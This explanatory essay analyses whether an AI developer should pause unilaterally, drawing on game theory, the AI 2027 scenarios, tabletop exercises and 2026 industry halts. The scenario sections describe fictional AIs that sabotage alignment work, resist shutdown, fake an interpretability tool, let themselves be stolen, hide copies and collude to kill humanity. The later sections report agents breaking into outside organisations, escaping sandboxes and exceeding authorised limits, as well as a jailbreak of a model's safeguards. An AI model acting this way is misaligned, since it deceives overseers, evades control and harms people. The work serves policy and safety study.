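The second change lowers the value of winning. People who argue for racing assume that the first country to build AGI gets a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate everyone else. But a rival only slightly behind might be able to resist, steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If AI improves itself very quickly, the winner might lose control of it and have no advantage.

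Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after these two changes, but it is still weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than holding back and sometimes better. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The argument therefore depends on the last change, which raises the value of mutual restraint to 5 and turns the game into a trust game. Holding back is then better if the rival is more than one-third likely to hold back too. That threshold is illustrative, because the payoffs are meant only to show an order of preference.

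The two philosophers take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a country that races encourages its rival to race too. They also acknowledge that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If it were so much worse that a mutual race had negative value, a country would do better to hold back alone, even if its rival raced.

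Their argument supports slowing down more directly than stopping. They define racing as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before others, so a country could decline to race and still build new models. They also wrote that no real race to AGI was under way in 2025, citing low government investment and the movement of staff between labs and countries. The fear of China that Axios described in July 2026 is the kind of belief they thought could start a race.

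Cooperation also adds this extra value only if the agreement works. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that states and companies would have strong incentives to cheat, and that even if inspectors caught them, nobody could force a large enough country to comply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions but admit that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. A country that holds back alone has no such agreement yet, and in every row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table it gets nothing if the other side races.

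### Pressure inside the project

A LessWrong post, *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, argues that a project might hurry even if every competitor disappeared, because people inside it could lose control by waiting.

In the post's thought experiment, a group of people enhance their own intelligence in stages, trying each new method on only a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. They then build a limited AI that copies their minds onto computers, where no competitor can threaten them and they have unlimited time. A majority can launch a far more powerful AI that would reorganise the world, and can also take away a member's vote.

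The most recently enhanced members then realise that the latest method has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away those members' votes. The changed members therefore have a reason to push for an early launch while they can still influence the design, even though nobody has properly checked the goals the powerful AI would have. They are also the most capable people in the group, so they may well persuade the rest.

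The post includes a simpler version with ordinary voters, in which a launch needs a two-thirds majority. One side has enough votes now but loses some every year, so it has a reason to act before its majority disappears.

The examples show that removing rivals doesn't guarantee patience, but not how often the problem would occur. The author accepts that every added detail makes the first scenario less likely. Many projects could avoid the problem by making a launch difficult and letting a cautious minority block it.

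A halted company also faces financial pressure to restart. In Kwa's sketch of an Anthropic pause, the company loses perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day, and after several weeks everyone is eager to fix up and release a model whose safety tests were inconclusive. Investors, or employees whose wealth is in company shares, could have reasons to restart early even if no rival was close. A halt with a fixed end date is especially vulnerable to this pressure because the date can arrive before the safety work has succeeded.

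### The facts in dispute

The two sides differ less in their values than in their estimates of four things.

Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* claims that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but published estimates of China's overall lag range from about two to seven months. That range matters a great deal even for a three-month national halt. According to Gan's formula for catch-up time, if the follower depends heavily on copying, a three-month halt would close about 41 percent of the capability gap when the lead is six months and about 77 percent when it is two and a half months.

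**Stopping alone is easier to justify when the labs are similarly careful.** In the invented example from the start, only the winner's system is dangerous. The careful lab has a 60 percent chance of winning and its system carries a 10 percent risk, while the careless lab's system carries a 30 percent risk. Suppose a coordinated halt would cut the total risk to 3 percent and has a 10 percent chance of happening if the careful lab keeps going. Stopping then reduces risk only if it raises the chance of a coordinated halt above 50 percent. If the careless lab's system carried a 15 percent risk instead, that chance would have to rise only to about 33 percent.

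The answer changes again if every programme is dangerous whether or not it wins. With the original 10 and 30 percent risks, even if stopping alone ends any chance of a coordinated halt, it reduces the total risk unless the careful lab had a better than 21 percent chance of arranging one by staying in the race. Outside testers could help narrow this dispute by running the same safety tests on every lab's models, including those used only internally.

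**When a halt would help most.** The case for saving the lead depends on a later halt being worth more than an earlier one. In Gan's model, an earlier halt is worth more within the takeoff period. But that period starts when AI can already do all the coding for AI research, which would have seemed very late to someone debating a pause in 2023. His result therefore doesn't justify stopping years before it, though it does count against saving the whole lead for the final months.

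The effect of a halt on a lab's safety research depends on how much of that research needs the newest models. If findings from today's models carry over to much more capable ones, the lab can continue most of its useful research during a halt. If they don't, it will learn less, and some of the dangerous problems will appear only after it restarts. Researchers could partly measure how well findings carry over by developing a safety method on an older model and checking whether it still works on its successors. A lab that had stopped could develop the method on its own models, but would need a competitor's help to test it on newer ones.

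## Written scenarios and role-played exercises

Scenario writers have to describe the weeks between a decision to stop alone and its result, a period that most arguments about stopping alone leave out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company that finds signs of misalignment in its best system while a Chinese rival is close behind. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The story splits at a single vote on whether to keep using the system and follows each outcome to its end.

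### The vote

By August 2027 in the story, the American company, OpenBrain, has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the Chinese company, DeepCent, has 10 percent. DeepCent has stolen one of OpenBrain's earlier models and is two months behind, but it advances at only about half OpenBrain's pace. China wants an arms control treaty, but American diplomats show no interest.

In September, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and could check its honesty in only a few areas. As a result, Agent-4 cares about continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown, and hardly cares about people. It quietly holds back the alignment research that might expose it, and plans to build a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company.

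The company's researchers notice that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its task doesn't call for it. But the probes produce false alarms, so the evidence is circumstantial.

The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have its predecessor, Agent-3, design a more transparent replacement. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee to decide. Opponents of a halt say the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the lead, unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The committee votes 6–4 for a halt in one ending and 6–4 against it in the other.

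### If the committee continues

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 becomes more careful and designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The company has about ten human alignment researchers to oversee the equivalent of 300,000 superhuman ones.

By November, Agent-5 effectively controls what the committee knows about it. It builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test but always reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. DeepCent is now three months behind, so racing has added one month to the lead. China's leader, who fears both American dominance and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

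During 2028, both countries give their AIs control of factories and weapons. DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, and it secretly agrees with Agent-5 that they will support each other against humans. In 2029, the two governments sign a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces both systems. Consensus-1 serves its two misaligned predecessors, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

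In this ending, Agent-4 and its successor cause the catastrophe, with DeepCent's AI as a partner, so the halted system's rival isn't the main source of danger. A coordinated halt was available in November, but the leader turned it down.

### If the committee slows down

Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the memory that the model's half a million copies share, so they have to communicate in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment experts, who question isolated copies about Agent-4's earlier research. The copies contradict one another. The experts discover that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal reasoning and has hidden its findings, which convinces the company to shut it down.

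Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so the researchers would notice any plot. Because of this transparency, Safer-1 speeds up AI research only about 20 times, whereas Agent-4 had reached 70. In November, the President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent.

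OpenBrain has nevertheless lost its lead by December. In January 2028, it completes Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the halt has delayed OpenBrain's best system by roughly three months. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but won't slow down, because it would fall further behind. It settles for a quick alignment method that doesn't work.

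OpenBrain then resumes racing and has a superintelligent system, Safer-4, by April. In July, DeepCent's AI secretly offers Safer-4 a deal that would give Safer-4's side most of the resources in space and DeepCent's AI the rest. The two systems again design Consensus-1 and an accompanying public treaty, but this time one of the two is aligned. War is averted, and in 2030 a bloodless coup planned by the AIs removes China's government.

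In this ending, OpenBrain switches off one model and works with weaker ones for a few months, but it never stops training. The story is therefore better evidence about replacing a dangerous system than about a company that stops developing AI.

### What the better ending needs

Several other things have to go right besides the vote. The authors give reasons for some and simply assume others.

| Condition | What happens in the story | Basis |
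|---|---|---|
| Researchers detect the problem | They catch Agent-4 | Assumed |
| The system accepts the shutdown | Agent-4 doesn't escape | Mostly assumed |
| The lead is long enough | Two months, gone by December | Estimated from computing power and espionage |
| The leader gets more computing power | Its share rises from 20 to 50 percent | Amount argued, companies' consent assumed |
| Alignment work succeeds | Safer-2 is aligned by January | Method argued, success assumed |
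| The rival will bargain | DeepCent's AI offers a deal | Enforcement argued, willingness assumed |

Both endings begin with someone catching Agent-4, which is a bigger assumption than it looks. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that they think it very plausible nobody would catch such a system. If nobody did, the committee would have nothing to vote on.

Readers have also asked why a system as capable as Agent-4 would let the company cut off its communications. One author replied that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at company politics, and that the committee could lock the memory before Agent-4 heard about the decision. He accepted that anyone still unconvinced could count this against the slowdown ending.

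The two-month lead is an estimate, and it is very short. At half OpenBrain's pace, DeepCent would need about four months to catch up if OpenBrain stopped completely, but DeepCent's own AI is speeding up too, and in the story it catches up in about two. The AI Futures Project's later worked example, which Gan used for his model, allowed twelve months. *AI 2027* also warns that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. If everything ran five times slower, the same lead would last ten months.

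Pooling computing power is probably essential to this ending. Without it, OpenBrain would have twice DeepCent's computing power instead of five times as much. Even with that advantage, and with American cyberattacks slowing China by 40 percent, OpenBrain's lead in February is modest. Its AI speeds up research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's. The authors argue that the United States could easily combine about half of the world's AI computing power, but say that doing so against the companies' wishes would be a political and legal nightmare. In the story, the companies agree in return for a share of control. The good ending therefore depends on a government closing five domestic competitors, which is very different from one company stopping while all its rivals carry on.

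*AI 2027* describes in some detail how the alignment work could succeed. Researchers would try many kinds of training on Safer-1, read its reasoning to see which goals had taken hold, and use the best method to train Safer-2. An aligned and readable Safer-2 could then help them check Safer-3, which is more capable but harder to read. The plan is sensible, but nobody knows whether it would work in a few months, or at all. By April in the scenario, AIs have written most of the safety case for Safer-4 and most of its tests, and the human researchers who beg for more time don't get it. Its authors acknowledge that the ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is harsher and describes the slowdown as full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

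The deal depends on that alignment work. Consensus-1 appears in both endings, with much the same public treaty and chip inspections. It protects people in one and kills nearly everyone in the other because Safer-4 is aligned and Agent-5 isn't. OpenBrain's halt doesn't make DeepCent's system safer. The danger from DeepCent ends because a stronger, aligned AI gives a misaligned one concessions in return for its cooperation, which is a peaceful version of first-arrival closure.

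The humans are less successful at bargaining. In December, China wants a mutual slowdown, but neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither is convinced that inspections would catch cheating. In February, Safer-3 suggests a compromise, but the President decides to try to win outright. In both endings, the follower is more willing to halt than the leader. People who argue against stopping alone usually fear the opposite.

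### How likely the authors think each ending is

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They found the second ending harder to write because they were aiming for a good outcome from a difficult situation. They also report that most of the people they had spoken to at frontier AI companies didn't expect to need a slowdown.

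The group considers the vote to slow down better than the vote to race, although it doesn't recommend the rest of the slowdown ending. In 2026 it published Plan A, a proposal for an internationally verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if the plan is adopted. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

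Neither figure applies to the slowdown ending, where one country slows briefly and then races again. Given its 75 percent risk estimate for a full-speed takeoff, the group clearly considers a coordinated slowdown much safer than racing. The risk from a brief unilateral slowdown presumably falls between the two.

### If the system resists

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two of the story's main assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 prepares for its own shutdown. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent.

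Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's security, so when Chinese hackers next try to steal a model, it lets them take a full copy of itself. At DeepCent, the copy starts working with the company's own misaligned AI. Meanwhile, the US government orders Agent-4 and a competitor's system, Elara-3, to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy it is running.

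The order comes too late. DeepCent soon freezes its copies of Agent-4 as well, but by then Agent-4 has helped DeepCent overtake the United States and has hidden more copies of itself on computers around the world. In November, Agent-4 publishes its weights online and offers to help dozens of governments, telling them that the Americans shut it down because it refused to serve American dominance.

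At the start of this scenario, DeepCent was more than six months behind, compared with two months in the original, but the theft erased that gap within weeks. A leader that plans a halt around its lead should therefore secure the system before discussing the shutdown anywhere the system can see. The developers in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending also had to secure their system, but they succeeded by locking Agent-4's memory.

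Close competitors also make a halt easier in this scenario, an effect the race models leave out. Washington can switch off Agent-4 partly because Elara-3 is nearly as good and looks more trustworthy. In the original story, a halt means OpenBrain has to go back to a weaker model, which is the main argument against it.

### Role-played exercises

A scenario's writer decides what every side does. In a role-played exercise, different people decide for each side, so a rival can respond in ways the organisers didn't expect.

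Intelligence Rising is a game about the AI race. It usually takes four to five hours and has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, 2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. It reports, among its main lessons, that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial.

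Those lessons support a coordinated halt more clearly than a unilateral one. Facilitators' experience is useful for spotting patterns but a poor basis for estimating how often a team that halts alone gets overtaken. Gruetzemacher also helped create the game, so the lessons may partly reflect its designers' assumptions.

Two tabletop exercises in the AI Futures Project's format came closer to testing who has to lead a halt. In one, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the participants expected the real one to be, and it led an international pause. One player reported that the humans won easily. In the other, China had the worried and competent government, and the remaining players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act. The AIs won easily, which the player attributed to China having much less leverage than the United States.

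This fits *AI 2027*, where China wants to stop but can't persuade America to join it. But the evidence is one player's account of two games, and the organisers decided in advance which government would be sensible. In the first game, players found a way to arrange a pause once they had a worried American government, but that doesn't show that a real one would succeed.

Other exercises examine one government's decision more closely. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants play senior members of the US National Security Council who must advise the President during an AI crisis. RAND reported on four runs of one scenario. Such an exercise can reveal that officials lack a plan for shutting a system down or disagree about who has the authority to do it. It can't show how the Chinese government would react, because all the participants play American officials.

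None of these methods can establish the probability that a halt would prevent a catastrophe. In the AI Futures exercises, the player representing the AIs draws their goals from a set that includes aligned and misaligned ones. If the organisers include more aligned goals, more games will end well, whatever the other players do. The outcome in *AI 2027* also depends on choices made in writing it, though this is harder to see. If each of the six conditions in the table independently had a 70 percent chance of holding, all six would hold only about 12 percent of the time. The 70 percent is invented, and a halt could also succeed by a route not in the table, but the calculation shows how a story can be plausible at every step and still unlikely as a whole.

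Role-played exercises could provide better evidence about how rivals react. Organisers could run the same starting position many times, require the leader to halt in half of the games, and record whether the other teams sped up, slowed down or offered a deal. The teams' choices would be informative even though the players weren't real officials, but how quickly a follower caught up would depend on the rules.

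## What happened when developers paused in 2026

AI developers halted systems several times between June and October 2026 while their rivals continued. One government order and a series of security failures caused these halts. None resulted from the promises to pause that companies had published in earlier years, and Anthropic had dropped the best known of those promises in February.

### What companies promise when rivals carry on

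Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced the company's earlier commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic justified the change with a version of the replacement argument. It said that if one developer paused to add protections and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so the earlier commitment had not been tested.

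*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a further reason. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly protections or pause, so the company had an incentive not to make that finding. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. A pledge to pause works badly when the company that made it also decides whether it applies and the evidence is unclear.

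In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people behind the change concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was committing to stop even if other developers continued, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who in 2023 had favoured promises to pause under set conditions, led development of the new version.

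Anthropic replaced the old pledge with three commitments that depend on its competitors. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
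| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Protections at least as good as theirs overall | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case where people disagree most about stopping alone. In such a race, Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are safe, so it promises only to copy good protections that are easy to adopt.

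Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead resembles the safety halt in Gan's two-country model, in which the leader stops for twelve months and restarts just as its only follower catches up. But Anthropic has to count every competitor, including American labs that may be only weeks behind, so its promise might require a halt of only a few weeks. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead.

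In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company went a little further, stating that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments don't cover. Nobody outside the company could enforce this statement of intent.

Anthropic has also set a procedure for going ahead when it believes the whole industry is creating a high level of risk. If it justifies its decision partly by the danger that rivals' models pose anyway, it must publish what it knows about how its models and protections compare with theirs, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision. These requirements make this argument harder to use casually, but they can't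 make Anthropic's comparison of itself with its rivals impartial.

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own clauses allowing them to do less to limit risk if competitors didn't take similar precautions. In the April version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its February Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

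### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The closest case to switching off a deployed system began with a US government order. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. The order took effect immediately and included foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

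The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before. On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company notice reproduced by Willison (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

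The suspension probably did little to reduce the danger that prompted it. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models that Anthropic lists could do the same. Anyone who wanted this help during the suspension could have got it from another company's model. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside researchers with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

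Anthropic's comparison covers only the technique in the report. Anthropic says Mythos 5, which runs on the same model as Fable 5, is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If Fable 5 had stayed available during those 18 days, anyone who found a more serious way around its safeguards would have gained abilities that no rival could supply. The suspension lowered that part of the state hazard, though nobody knows by how much. It didn't change the step hazard, because Anthropic had already trained the model.

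After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined the work. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. This is the clearest case in 2026 of competitors working on a shared safeguard after a halt. But they may have been responding more to the government than to Anthropic's example, since any of them could receive the next order.

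### OpenAI's August pause

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company had already briefly paused access to an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had behaved in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and had restricted researchers' access to it. This was the clearest case that year of a developer switching off a single system. But the prototype was an internal model that OpenAI had never planned to release, so the company gave up no product. OpenAI also said the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, so switching it off didn't eliminate models of that size, even at OpenAI.

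The company also interrupted its wider research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes three steps. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed this work in stages as each part met new controls. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

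OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research, training or customer products. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the hold, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, according to OpenAI. A company can therefore stop some of its training and still use existing models to speed up work on the next ones.

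OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements for it, and still held back some smaller experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company wrote the requirements itself and decided when it had met them.

The pause led OpenAI to isolate its research systems more strongly from the internet and to monitor them much more widely. Before the break-in, it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Under the new rules, if the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

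OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, so with a fixed amount of computing power, the company could do about 17 percent less of that work. The August halt therefore led to a small, lasting slowdown in one kind of research, which may affect catastrophic risk more than the two-week halt itself.

Evidence about the next model, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, using tests built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. A different test by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by The Next Web in September, was much less reassuring. In a simulation with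 OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack nobody had requested in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for Sol.

Neither result measures the effect of the pause. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running lines of alignment research, which presumably began well before August. The Institute's result may partly reflect the model's greater skill, since a more capable model is more likely to complete an attack it attempts.

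OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so the model would probably have come out earlier without the pause. But the delay was short enough that customers may barely have noticed it.

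### The September pause

Twenty-three days after OpenAI restarted its large run, another of its research models gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models.

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. However, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and counted 11 days since the pause began, which suggests 20 September. The Press Trust of India also gave 20 September, citing OpenAI's report on the incident.

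This pause covered more than the August one. OpenAI stopped evaluating its most capable models as well as training, and the work it resumed on 1 October included internal use of those models. The pause therefore reduced some of the state hazard inside the company for 11 days, along with the step hazard of further training. The only use OpenAI mentions is internal, which suggests that customers kept access to the models already on sale.

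OpenAI used the pause to attack its own defences with teams of AI agents, which tried to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how the company had set up its services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that some of these weaknesses had allowed the agents to reach the live internet. The company fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and barred internet access for frontier training. It says it found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially use while hiding from the company's monitors.

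The August work left serious flaws in place, even though the company had delayed its largest run to look for them. The September search found flaws that might otherwise have remained through the next rounds of training, when the models would have been more capable. Eleven days of searching can therefore be useful without making the systems safe, because nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed.

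Some of the benefit went to people outside OpenAI. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in its source code in February, before anyone knew that it created a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since released updated versions. Every developer that uses the tool is now a little safer, including OpenAI's competitors, whose gains from a unilateral halt are mostly discussed in terms of speed.

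The Straits Times also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research published a review of OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review was a pilot from earlier in 2026, so it did not result from the September pause, but it shows that outsiders could find weaknesses the company had missed. OpenAI's account of the restart does not describe any role for outside reviewers in deciding when training could resume.

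### Anthropic's paused training and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic halted some of its own work that summer. In July, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations. On 31 August, it announced that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Anthropic continued its other development and released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

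None of Anthropic's three competitor commitments obviously required this pause. Anthropic had no clear lead over OpenAI, and its rivals had not shown that they had contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic instead used the freedom to pause that it had written into its policy in April and July. So a developer without a binding pledge may still stop when it finds a specific fault in its own work. A fault that takes a year to repair would be a harder test, because the company could lose far more to its competitors.

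Later in September, OpenAI withheld a finished or nearly finished model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

As with any withheld release, most of the step hazard had already passed, and some state hazard remained inside the company. The case is better evidence about testing than about competition. OpenAI gave up the release because it had measured a defect, the model's tendency to ignore its limits, that would also have made the model hard to sell to businesses. Safety and commercial interest favored the same decision, as they did for the July prototype, but they may not when a dangerous model follows instructions well.

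### What rivals did in the same weeks

The table lists the halts alongside releases from the main American competitors. The release dates come mostly from press reports: Hindustan Times for Muse Glimmer, 9to5Mac for Grok 4.6 and Fable 5.1, iClarified for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Reuters for Opus 5.5, and 9to5Google for Gemini 4 Argon.

| Date in 2026 | Halts and restarts | Releases and announcements |
|---|---|---|
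| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | |
| 28 July | OpenAI announces that it has deactivated its research prototype | |
| 10 August | | Meta releases Muse Glimmer, a model anyone can download |
| 12 August | | xAI releases Grok 4.6 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its two-week pause and the held run | |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the held run | |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces that it paused some training environments | |
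| 1 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 2 September | | Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 3 September | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also newly out |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins its second pause | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 30 September | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first |
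| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | |

All four of OpenAI's main American rivals released at least one model between 10 August and 30 September. No company said it was stopping because OpenAI had. So the pauses didn't start a general halt, though two weeks of partial restraint were unlikely to.

The table gives no good evidence that rivals sped up either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reflects the common fear that rivals will speed up, but Meta released Muse Glimmer eight days before OpenAI announced its pause, and Grok 4.6 also came out before the announcement. Developers usually need months to train and test a major model, so even the September releases mostly reflect decisions made before the pause. If a rival did respond to OpenAI in August by buying more chips or moving staff to capability research, the effect might not appear in a product until well into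 2027.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Nothing in his account suggests that OpenAI's example caused the delay, and the summer's break-ins gave every developer its own reason to check its systems.

That common cause also makes it hard to interpret Anthropic's pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some reinforcement learning over the summer, each just after discovering that its agents had broken into outside organisations. They could both have paused without either influencing the other.

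Rivals also had little time to respond. OpenAI announced the two-week pause in the past tense, so competitors apparently learned about it only when it was over. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a leader that slows down can prompt its rival to slow down too, partly because the rival sees it happen. OpenAI's competitors could respond in time only to the hold on the largest run, which lasted ten more days. OpenAI didn't ask them to pause too. *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, a forum discussion, quotes Altman as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

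Shared commitments came later and through other channels, after a September essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on pacing AI development and a voluntary White House accord. Those commitments focused more on outside evaluators and auditors than on how long anyone paused training.

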